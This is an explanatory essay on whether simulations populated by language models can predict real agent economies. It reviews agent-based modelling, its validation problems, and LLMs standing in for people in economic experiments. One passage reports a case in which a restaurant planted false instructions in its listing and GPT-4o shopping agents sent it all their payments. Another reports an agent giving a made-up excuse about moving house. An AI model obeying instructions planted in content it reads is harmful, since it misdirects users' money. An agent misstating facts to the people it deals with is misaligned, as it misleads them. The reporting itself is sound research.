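# Can simulations populated by language models predict how real agent economies will behave?

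## What would it mean for a simulation to predict an agent economy?

An LLM-populated simulation is an artificial market or society in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the participants' decisions. For example, researchers might instruct one model to act as a buyer and another to act as a seller. Ordinary software passes offers between them and records who traded with whom and at what price. Researchers use these simulations both to study people and to anticipate how agent economies will behave. An agent economy is real trade in which software agents search, negotiate, set prices or pay on behalf of people or firms.

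The technique descends from the agent-based model (ABM), which derives collective outcomes from the interactions of many individually programmed agents. In a traditional ABM, a programmer writes each trader's rule, such as "bid ten per cent below your value". In an LLM-populated simulation, a paragraph of English replaces the rule, and the trader's behaviour depends on both that paragraph and the model's training. The trader can now read a menu or answer an unexpected question, but nobody has written down its decision rule.

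A simulation predicts an agent economy if it yields a claim about the real market that nobody has yet checked there and that is specific enough to turn out false. One such claim would be "Sellers who answer first will win most of the orders", whereas "Agents may have biases" is hardly specific enough.

### One simulated sale

The smallest simulation needs only one prompt per trader. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces the prompt given to buyers in its double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices. The prompt assigns the model the role of one of three buyers facing three sellers. It specifies what one unit of the good is worth to the model and defines the payoff as that value minus the price, or zero if the model buys nothing. The model may not bid more than the value, so the value also serves as a budget. The reply must be in a fixed, machine-readable format,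 with one sentence of reasoning and a number.

Code then ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asking prices from lowest to highest, pairs them in order as long as the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and sets the price of each trade halfway between the two. If a buyer with a value of 10 bids 8 and is paired with a seller asking 6, they trade at 7 and the buyer earns 3. The persona is the part of the prompt that gives a model its identity and goals. The scaffold is the code around the model: tools, memory, message formats and decision rules.

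Simulating a sale that involves search and conversation takes more scaffolding. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, simulates a market of restaurants and diners. One sample customer, Alice, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Alice is a row in a synthetic dataset, which a language model turned into a request in plain English. Her assistant agent receives the request, the average price of the dish, and an instruction to find a restaurant that meets every requirement at the lowest price.

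The agents' five possible actions are searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying, and fetching new messages. Alice's agent searches and gets restaurant names and short descriptions, ten to a page. The descriptions may not mention whether there is a band, so the agent messages some of the restaurants to ask. Each restaurant has its own agent, which has access to the menu and the list of amenities but not to Alice's budget. The restaurant's agent answers and may send a proposal with items and prices. Alice's agent accepts by sending a payment that cites the proposal, and a central layer records the transaction.

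The simulator then works out how well Alice did:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets all of Alice's requirements and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22 to Alice. A $10 plate at a restaurant with both amenities leaves her $12 better off, while a $9 plate at a restaurant without music leaves her $9 worse off. Consumer welfare, the main measure of how the market performed, is the sum of these figures over all completed transactions. The researchers invented the preferences, so they can calculate welfare exactly, but this also makes the result weaker evidence about real diners.

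One sale is weak evidence because the same model can act differently when given the same task again. Bansal and colleagues made five runs of each experiment, each a complete execution of the simulation from a given starting point, and reported the mean and spread. The payments company Visa (2026) gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks. The models passed 57.2% of attempts, but passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. The second figure would have been about 19% if each attempt had been an independent draw with a 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if the model and task had fully determined the outcome, so the results were partly due to chance. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of chance, but not an error that every run shares, such as a wrong assumption about what Alice wants.

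### Standing in for people, standing in for software

In a human-surrogate simulation, the language models stand in for people, while in a deployed-agent simulation they stand in for the software agents that will act in the real market. The code may be identical, but the results have to match human behavior in the first case and the behavior of the deployed agents in the second.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reruns the economist Vernon Smith's market experiments with language models in place of human traders. Smith showed in 1962 that human traders, each knowing only their own value or cost, converge on the competitive price. If the models failed to converge, they would be poor stand-ins for those traders, but they might still be excellent stand-ins for trading software built on the same models.

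*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets, in which expert sellers know more than their customers, with human results that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. The designs match except that the human sellers earned a small sum for staying out of the market and the simulated ones earned nothing. Simulated sellers with an "efficiency-loving" objective frequently made losses, though they could have declined to trade and ended at zero. This seems a poor prediction of how human sellers behave. But if a firm used the same model with the same prompt to sell its services, the simulation would be forecasting that firm's losses, and adjusting the simulated sellers to behave like people would make the forecast worse.

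A model's success at simulating people also doesn't show that it can predict agents. Even if it reproduces human haggling to the cent, that is little evidence that it can predict a checkout agent that runs on a different model, with a private prompt, a spending cap and regular updates. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that populations of agents deserve study in their own right, not merely as simulations of human society.

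The second kind of simulation still involves people, who tell the agent what they want, set its limits and decide whether to use it at all. Even if the simulated agents are exact copies of the commercial product, they need customers, and if those customers are invented, as Alice is, the simulation contains a guess about people.

### What agent economies exist in late 2026

Shopping agents are now available to the public. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocked the agent from its site (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). This difference in access matters for simulators because the Microsoft market lets any agent find and contact any other,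 which the real market does not.

Payment systems for agents are newer still. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service that lets an agent pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. It launched on November 13 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for US subscribers on the Pro plan. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

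The sums that agents spend are tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain which found that AI assistants bring in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Trust is one obstacle. A survey Visa released in September found that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but 23% trusted one to handle payments.

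Trading bots on financial exchanges are a much larger agent economy, if they count as one. Lee and colleagues would rather call them a society of the firms that run them, because the bots they have in mind follow strategies that people programmed beforehand. A traditional ABM, with the strategy written out as a rule, probably models such bots more closely than anything built from a language model.

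Some trials use real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents acting for 69 of the company's employees made 186 deals for personal belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. Trials like this are unusually important because most predictions about markets with agents on both sides can't yet be checked against commercial data. Bansal and colleagues noted in 2025 that shopping agents were built on the assumption that they would not be dealing with other agents.

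### How strong a claim can a simulation support?

"The simulation predicts X" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in how much of the real market the simulation has to get right. From the least demanding to the most:

1. Something can happen. One clear case is enough. In the experiments described in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a restaurant planted false instructions in its own business description, and customer agents running on GPT-4o then sent it all of their payments. Software of this kind can fail in this way. How many real sellers would try the trick, and whether newer models would fall for it, are separate matters.

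2. Why it happens. Agents in the same market bought worse when the search tool returned more restaurants. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists draw agents into conversations with unsuitable restaurants, whose offers may arrive early, and that agents tend to accept early offers. A follow-up could hold back every proposal until all the restaurants had answered. If the loss vanished, the explanation would have passed a serious test. Simulations are good at this work, since an experimenter can switch off one cause at a time, which the owner of a live marketplace can seldom do.

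3. Which way an outcome moves when a rule changes. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) gives four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of market rules, from sealed bids that a central mechanism matches to one-to-one bargaining between random pairs. A design like this can support a claim that central matching raises allocative efficiency, the gains from trade achieved as a share of the largest gains possible. To carry that claim over to a real platform, one must also believe that nothing left out of the simulation pushes harder the other way. Sellers who dislike the new rule might leave, for example, and simulated sellers cannot.

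4. How large the effect will be. Going from 3 search results to 100 lowered consumer welfare for every model that Bansal and colleagues tested in this way. For GPT-4o the loss was 4.3%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 65.4%. A platform that must weigh longer lists against its sellers' wish to appear on them needs the number, and here the number varies fifteenfold with the model the shoppers happen to use. A forecast would need the mix of models in actual use, along with realistic shoppers, restaurants and search tools.

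These claims are ordered by difficulty, and a claim can skip a step, since someone may predict the direction correctly without knowing the cause. The order also limits what a failed prediction refutes. If a simulation predicts a 40% loss and the real market shows a 10% loss, the prediction was wrong about the size but right about the direction.

### Construct validity, external validity and robustness

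Construct validity is whether a simulation contains the thing it claims to study, such as a seller who seeks profit. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent, which had no home, explained a late reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human who chats online instead of acting as somebody's agent. Agents that act as if they were the clients would weaken the construct validity of a simulation meant to show how representatives bargain for their clients. But if the commercial product has the same habit, a simulation of deployed agents should have it too.

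A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting where it was obtained. The traders in Project Deal were volunteers from a single company, each with $100 to spend, who were dealing with colleagues. One asked for a gentle negotiator because it mattered to be "thought of as nice". Prices set under those conditions may not carry over to a firm that will never meet its customers.

A conclusion is robust if it survives reasonable changes in prompt, model and set-up. Microsoft reported that planted false instructions captured every payment from agents running on GPT-4o but changed no choices by agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. The conclusion that planted instructions take over the market is therefore not robust, while the narrower conclusion that some models are vulnerable to them is better supported. Even a result that held for every model could fail outside the simulation, because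 all the models would have been serving the same invented customers. One of those customers, Alice, gets no value from a meal that lacks one item on her list, but a real diner might accept it.

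## Why were agent-based models hard to trust before language models?

Most doubts about LLM-populated simulations are older than language models. Social scientists have built ABMs since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling used one to show how segregated neighbourhoods can arise from the separate decisions of households. The method spread in the 1990s as computers became cheap. From about 2010 it lost ground to the analysis of digital data, partly because journals began to demand tests against real data that many ABMs could not meet, according to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

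One of the field's best-known results shows how easily a researcher can credit the agents with an outcome produced by the market's rules.

### Traders who bid at random

In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, and economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that when students traded by keyboard, the price soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place and asked Sunder for one to compete against.

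The program that Sunder wrote with Dhananjay Gode had a one-line strategy. A seller asked for a random price between the unit's cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the unit's value. These traders could not make an offer that would lose them money, but they had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to increase their profit. When 12 copies traded with one another, allocative efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as with the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug and found many, but none that changed the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) credited the efficiency largely to the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

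A small market shows why random bids do so well. In an example from Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, the buyers' values are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The gains are largest if the first six on each side trade:

110 + 90 + 70 + 50 + 30 + 10 = 360

The price of each trade doesn't affect this total, because it only moves money between buyer and seller. The total depends only on who trades, and the ban on losses tends to select the traders who add the most to it. The buyer with a value of 140 draws a bid above 60 in 57% of cases and the buyer with a value of 65 in 8%, while the buyer with a value of 50 never can. Mistakes also reduce the total only slightly. If the buyer with a value of 50 takes the place of the buyer with a value of 65, the market loses 15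 of its 360, or about 4%.

Random traders do worse in other markets. Gode and Sunder calculated that when only one trade is worth making and an unlimited number of other traders should stay out, expected efficiency falls to about 80% at worst. So no fixed score shows that traders are intelligent, and a researcher has to run random traders in the same market to find out how efficient its rules make it without intelligence. In *Who Should Know What?*, the prompt forbids language-model buyers to bid above their value, as Gode and Sunder's code did, so high efficiency there would be little evidence of the models' intelligence unless random bidders did worse.

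### What the random traders could not do

Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint, which made it look like one of the market's rules. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a budget constraint wouldn't stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $80 for a good they value at $60. The market's organisers have no reason to prevent that bid, and they couldn't anyway, because they don't know what the good is worth to the buyer. The restriction therefore comes from the trader, who refuses to lose money. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the market no longer reached efficient outcomes.

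Sunder still regards the condition as so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a budget. But the difference matters in practice for software agents. A shopping agent with a $50 spending limit has an ordinary budget, and it can spend all $50 on a meal worth $22 to its owner. Gode and Sunder's numbers are still correct, but they support the narrower conclusion that the rules of a double auction produce high efficiency if the traders at least know what the good is worth to them and refuse to lose money on it.

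The claim that prices converged has held up less well. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices varied within a trading period and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with simulated traders that used past bids and trades to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, so a little learning was enough to reduce the variation to about the human level.

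Brewer and colleagues had already tested what caused the apparent convergence. In the small market above, the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and leave. The first trade can be at any price from 30 to 140, but if the pairs trade in order, the sixth must be between 55 and 65. Prices therefore approach the competitive level because the range of possible prices narrows. To remove this effect, Brewer and colleagues kept supply and demand constant by passing each value or cost to another trader once someone had used it or two minutes had passed. People still converged on the competitive price, but random traders did not. The experiment did not establish what people do differently that makes prices converge.

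Even the efficiency result depends on a detail of the auction. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2009) varied the resampling rule, which cancels all standing offers after each trade so that everyone draws a new price. In the published version, they replicate Gode and Sunder's results but conclude that these depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol.

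Random traders are still useful. In theory, a price ceiling above the market price should have no effect, yet in laboratory markets it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders account for many, but not all, of these discrepancies. A theory of the traders' behaviour has to explain the rest.

### Different models, the same pattern

Random traders had only one rule, but most ABMs have many, and each rule brings free parameters, which are numbers the modeller can choose because no data settle them. One example is how quickly a simulated firm raises its price when stocks run low. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) warn that a model may have so many free parameters that it can generate any result. A good fit to the data then explains nothing, and it is hard to tell which assumption caused which outcome.

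A related problem is equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms lead to the same pattern. Windrum and colleagues point to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model of economic growth, in which firms search for better techniques without knowing which is best. The model reproduces how output, capital, labour and wages changed over time, but so do conventional growth models, in which firms optimise. Those data therefore cannot establish which account of firms is right, although the two might imply different effects of a research subsidy.

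The usual test of these models was also weak. Modellers compared their output with a stylised fact, a broad empirical regularity such as the skewed distribution of firm sizes, in which a few firms are huge and most are small. Many different random processes generate that distribution, so reproducing it rules out very little. Windrum and colleagues describe early validation as often little more than a cursory comparison of a few runs with some very general facts. Modellers also knew most of these facts before building their models, and only a minority tried to predict new data.

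Even detailed history is hard to test a model against, because it happened only once. The computer industry might have developed quite differently from the same beginnings. If so, a good model might reproduce the industry's actual path only rarely, and one that always reproduced it could be wrong.

Windrum and colleagues suggested that modellers try to match many facts at once, and check the agents' rules against evidence about individual behaviour as well as checking the totals. Ten years later, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reported that the standard for publication was still qualitative agreement with large-scale patterns, the second-lowest level on a four-level scale.

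### A norm that usually collapsed

A model can also mislead because it was stopped too early. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of how a group might sustain a norm against cheating even though members who punish cheats are worse off for doing so. Each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and vengefulness. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Before deciding, the agent is given the probability that any given agent will see it cheat, and it cheats if its boldness exceeds that probability. A witness punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. If it does, it loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. After four rounds the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations.

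Axelrod concluded that the norm collapses in this version because agents do better if they leave the punishing to others. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish witnesses who don't punish a cheat. The norm became established in all five runs of 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reprogrammed Axelrod's model from its published description and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as he had found. Over the longer runs it usually collapsed. When almost nobody is bold, the only cheating left is the kind that others are unlikely to see. A witness who ignores it is just as unlikely to be caught, so agents do better by not punishing. Vengefulness then declines until cheating is worthwhile again.

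The conclusion also depended on the sizes of the payoffs. In a single round, an agent could gain at most 3 points by cheating but could lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the penalty of this second layer of punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. But when they raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. The larger reward kept agents slightly bolder, so others saw more cheating, and witnesses who ignored it were caught more often.

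Axelrod also did not specify exactly how he brought the population back to 20 after each generation, or what happens when every agent has earned the same amount. Galan and Izquierdo had to choose a rule for both, and they note that a different rule for the second can change the long-run results significantly.

They don't criticize Axelrod for this, since he could not have run a million generations on the computers of 1986. Nothing in the model ties a generation to a length of real time, so we can't tell whether the hundredth generation is the short run or the long run. That makes it hard to dismiss the millionth generation on the grounds that real societies change too much for it to matter. Other researchers were at least able to examine Axelrod's model. Larooij and Törnberg write that when researchers tried to replicate ABMs, they almost never could, and that some findings turned out to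 be software bugs.

### The remedies

Ecologists produced the most widely used remedy for incomplete descriptions. Grimm, Berger and colleagues introduced the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol in 2006 as a standard outline for describing a model. The overview gives the model's purpose, its entities and variables, and the order of events. The design concepts cover matters such as how agents adapt and where chance comes in, and the details include the starting values, any input data and every sub-rule. Axelrod's method for restoring the population to 20 would have had its own place in this outline, so its omission would have been obvious. A full description lets other people rebuild a model and find where it goes wrong, though it doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

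Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds, but there can be too many combinations to test them all. A model with ten parameters and five plausible values for each has 9.8 million settings. Running each setting once, at one second per run, would take 113 days, and averaging out chance would require repeated runs. Modellers therefore run a well-chosen sample and fit a fast statistical approximation, called a surrogate, to the results. In one growth model that Fagiolo and colleagues discuss, a surrogate correctly classified more than 80% of parameter combinations with a small fraction of the computation.

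To choose the parameters in the first place, modellers can use the method of simulated moments. A moment is a summary statistic, such as an average or a variance. The modeller picks several, calculates them from real data, runs the model under many settings and keeps the setting that comes closest:

best setting = the one that minimises distance(real moments, simulated moments)

Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%, and 1.5% of days bring extreme moves. A market model produces 1.2% and 0.1% with one setting, and 1.3% and 1.4% with another. The squared gaps add up to 1.96 for the first setting and 0.02 for the second, so the modeller would choose the second. If the modeller had matched only the standard deviation, they would have chosen the first.

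The choice of moments is thus partly arbitrary and can determine the result. Fagiolo and colleagues list this among the method's drawbacks, along with its heavy demands on computing. They also report a test by Francesco Lamperti that shows how little a single moment can reveal. Lamperti took nine simple statistical processes, treated each in turn as the real one, and checked whether various measures could identify it. Comparing averages identified the true process 44% of the time, and comparing variances 22%. A new measure, based on the patterns of rises and falls, identified it 88% of the time.

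A model that matches patterns in the data may still have the wrong causes, which matters if someone wants to use it to choose a policy. Mattia Guerini and Alessio Moneta tested this by estimating which economic variables drive which others, once from US data for 1959 to 2014 and once from the output of a large macroeconomic ABM. Depending on the statistical method, the model reproduced the sign of between 65% and 80% of the relationships. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the model still got the sign wrong for 20% to 35% of them.

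By 2017 researchers had many techniques for validating agent-based models but no guide to which one suited which problem, and most of the newer techniques tested only aggregate figures. Fagiolo and colleagues concluded that validation can never show that a model is correct, though it should eventually expose a bad one.

### Two models that faced real data

Two ABMs are often cited as proof that the method can nevertheless predict. One was a simulation of dealers and investors that the NASDAQ stock exchange commissioned before it switched from pricing in fractions of a dollar to pricing in cents in 2001. Darley and Outkin describe it in *A NASDAQ Market Simulation* (2007). The simulation suggested that smaller price steps could make it harder for the market to find the right price, and could even widen the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. This could happen because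 some traders wait for others to quote a price and then improve on it by the smallest possible step, which costs them very little when the step is a cent.

This forecast was made in advance and was specific enough to be proved wrong. Bessembinder's *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization* (2003) found that quoted spreads fell substantially after the switch, contrary to the forecast. Investors did complain of traders stepping a cent ahead of their orders, so the simulation had identified a real tactic, but the tactic did not outweigh the direct benefit of finer prices. The case is better evidence that an ABM can reveal a mechanism than that it can predict the net effect.

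The stronger case comes from macroeconomics. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues built a model of Austria with millions of simulated people and firms, covering every sector of the economy. They took its inputs from national accounts, censuses and business statistics, which left far less room for convenient guesses. They then forecast variables such as output and inflation for periods they had not used to fit the model. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from two standard tools, vector autoregressions (which extrapolate from the past movements of several variables) and the equilibrium models many central banks use.

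Matching those rivals is an achievement for a method that had rarely been used for such forecasts, but it is less convincing as evidence that the simulated behaviour is right. The firms in the model form their expectations by simple extrapolation, so some of the model's accuracy may come from extrapolation, as its statistical rival's does. The ABM's advantage is that it can break a forecast down by industry. It also drew on decades of official statistics, and nothing similar exists yet for economies of shopping agents.

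### What language models ease and what they worsen

Language models help most with the problem of hand-written behaviour. Critics of ABMs complained that modellers assumed whatever rules seemed sensible, and reduced people who remember, argue and tell stories to a short list of if-then statements. A language model doesn't need such a list, but the modeller still makes assumptions in the prose of the persona and the scaffold.

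This makes sensitivity analysis harder. A modeller can raise a firm's speed of price adjustment from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, but the wording of a prompt has no such scale, and there is no obvious list of equally suitable prompts to test. The language model also has billions of parameters, none of which has a known economic meaning. Estimation by simulated moments can adjust the prompt or the mix of models, but the fitted result does little to explain why the agents behave as they do. Nobody can yet derive a language model's bid from its parameters in the way that Galan and Izquierdo derived the collapse of Axelrod's norm from the payoffs.

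Language models also make long runs impractical. In Galan and Izquierdo's main experiment, 20 agents decided whether to cheat four times per generation, for up to a million generations in each of 1,000 runs. That is as many as 80 billion decisions, not counting those about punishment. If each decision required a language model call costing a hundredth of a cent, the experiment would cost up to $8 million.

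Galan and Izquierdo could re-implement Axelrod's agents 19 years later from a few pages of text, but an agent that runs on a commercial language model can't be rebuilt from its description if the developer has since changed or withdrawn the model. Stylised facts also become weaker tests, because a fact may have been in the language model's training data, and the model may repeat it even if the simulated market did nothing to produce it.

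Opacity is less of a problem when a simulation represents deployed AI agents than when it uses models to stand in for people, because the real trader is then equally opaque software. A researcher who runs the same software can reproduce the trader's behaviour without understanding it, but only until that software is updated.

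## Do language models reproduce individual choices from human economic experiments?

Economists have spent decades recording what people do in small, well-defined situations, such as whether they call a price unfair, how they divide money with a stranger, and how many steps ahead they think in a guessing game. Researchers can put the same situations to a language model and compare its answers with the human ones. These situations involve no auction, so market rules can't produce a good match by themselves, the way they largely did for Gode and Sunder's random traders.

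So far, language models have predicted people's average answers to familiar kinds of questions fairly well. They are much worse at predicting how people differ from one another, and their accuracy in unfamiliar situations varies.

### Homo silicus

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a language model is an implicit model of a person. They call it *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational individual of economic theory. An economist gives Homo economicus a budget, some information and a set of preferences, and deduces what it will do. With Homo silicus, the economist writes the same things into a prompt and runs the model to find out. The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported results from GPT-3, and the February 2026 version uses dozens of newer models.

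The argument that language models can reproduce human choices starts from their training data, which include most published social science and a great deal of ordinary writing in which people haggle, review products, complain about prices and explain their decisions. Developers then train the models to follow instructions, which is why giving a model a persona can change its choices.

One objection is that text records what people say, while economists prefer to trust what people do. Horton and colleagues reply that much online text is people telling third parties how they would handle a negotiation, or records of actual purchases and ratings, and that it isn't mostly buyers lying to sellers about what they would pay. They accept that simulations deserve more trust in settings that such text covers well. Letting software shop on one's behalf is probably too new to be one of them.

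They also claim less for the method than its critics sometimes assume, since they see a simulation as closer to a theory than to data. Suppose an economist wonders why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. A simulated job seeker choosing between a start-up and a large employer might bring up the risk of layoffs, which would give the economist something to measure. The economist would still need human data to find out whether layoffs matter to real job seekers. By this standard, a simulation can succeed by suggesting a good hypothesis, but a business that wants to know how many customers will accept an offer needs more than a hypothesis.

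Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, and all three authors declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for their simulations. Anyone can rerun the experiments with that code.

### The price of a snow shovel

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked members of the public about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question using six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, with the price raised to $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in all.

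Left-leaning personas always condemned the rise to $20, while conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. Larger rises generally drew more disapproval. This fits the human result, but the match is weak evidence because Kahneman and his co-authors didn't report their respondents' politics. If left-leaning personas object and right-leaning ones don't, some mixture of the two will yield 82%. The answers were also strangely uniform. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

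GPT-4 might have memorised the study, so Horton and colleagues ran three checks of 2,400 answers each. They translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten variants, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and had it write ten "adversarial" variants designed to make people answer differently. In both sets of variants, personas further to the right still tended to rate the price rises as fairer. The pattern was less clear in the translations, where liberals rated the rises as fairer than moderates did, and conservatives rated them about the same as moderates. Each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on a four-point scale, so going from $16 to $100 would lower it by between a third and three quarters of a point.

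These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating a memorized answer about snow shovels. They don't show that its answers are right, because nobody asked people the new questions. A model that had only learned the stereotype that conservatives don't mind high prices could pass all three checks.

### Habit, risk and hiring

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1988 that people favour an option more when the question presents it as the existing arrangement. Horton and colleagues asked five language models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented each division in turn as the current one. All five models showed the bias, but to different degrees. Horton and colleagues' estimates imply that describing an option as the current one multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o.

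A more recent experiment, by the economist Ryan Oprea, asks participants what certain sum they would accept in place of a payout from 100 boxes, some of which hold $25 and the rest nothing. In one version, the payout is the contents of a random box. In the other, it is the average of all the boxes, so ten full boxes pay exactly $2.50, without risk. Participants made the same pattern of errors in both versions, which suggests that behaviour long attributed to risk attitudes comes partly from the difficulty of the calculation. Critics think the participants mistook the second version for a lottery. In the simulation, the more capable models often gave the correct value, but they showed the human errors most clearly when the persona was "very bad at math". Horton and colleagues take this as suggestive support for Oprea, but say that human data are needed to settle the dispute.

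The last of their experiments follows a field study in which Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market. Employers hired almost as often but chose more productive workers. In the simulated version, an employer chooses between a novice dishwasher who asks for $13 an hour and one with a year's experience who asks for between $12 and $17. A $15 minimum raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 models, the minimum increased the experience of the person hired by about one month, or by three months if the prompt gave the typical wage as $12.

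Some of that effect follows from simple arithmetic. An experienced worker who asks for $14 an hour costs a dollar more than the novice without the minimum wage but the same with it, so an employer who values experience at less than a dollar an hour will switch to the experienced worker. The prompt also required the employer to hire somebody, so the simulation could not reproduce the field study's other main finding, that hiring hardly fell.

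### Dividing money between two people

The remaining experiment comes from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, who in 2002 had one player, B, choose how much money both players would receive. In one example the options are:

Left: A gets 400 and B gets 600
Right: A gets 700 and B gets 300

Charness and Rabin described B's preferences with a formula:

B's utility = (ρr + σs) × A's payoff + (1 − ρr − σs) × B's payoff

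Here r is 1 if B gets at least as much as A, and s is 1 if B gets at most as much as A; otherwise they are 0. So ρ is the weight B places on A's payoff when B is ahead, and σ is the weight when B is behind. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1. Left puts B ahead and Right puts B behind:

Left: 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 600 = 520
Right: 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 300 = 340

This B chooses Left. A more generous B, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.6, would value Left at 500 and Right at 540, and so choose Right.

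The formula needs new assumptions and new estimates to account for a third player or for the players being friends. A language model can work from a prompt that mentions either, which Horton and colleagues regard as a key advantage over conventional theory.

Without personas, the models chose quite differently from people, even though the 2002 paper is almost certainly in their training data. Llama 3 70B's choices were rather selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total payoff. But when given a persona that cared only about its own payoff, only about fairness or only about the total, the models nearly always chose accordingly. Horton and colleagues then searched for the mixture of these three personas that best matched the human choices in six simple games. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10%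 concerned with fairness.

They also applied the mixtures to two-stage games, in which A either takes a fixed division or leaves the decision to B. In one of them, A can take a guaranteed 500 or let B decide whether A gets 800 or nothing. The mean squared error was 0.094 with the fitted personas and 0.182 without any. Fitting helped, but the simulation still typically missed the share of people choosing an option by about 31 percentage points (the square root of 0.094), compared with about 43 without personas.

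### Games that nobody had played

The two-stage games come from the same 2002 paper, so a stricter test needs games that no training data can contain. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) starts with a known game and then moves to less familiar ones.

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The safe request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, and someone who expects 19 should ask for 18. The request therefore shows roughly how many steps ahead a player thinks. Among 108 students in the original experiment, 62% asked for 17 or 18.

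In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave this game to eight models, 1,000 times each. Most of the models' answers were 19 or 20. Claude 3 Opus sometimes picked a high number to be fair to the other player, and some models misunderstood the rules. Gao and colleagues also collected answers and demographic details from 143 Americans and wrote the details into personas for the models, but the models' answers became no more varied or humanlike.

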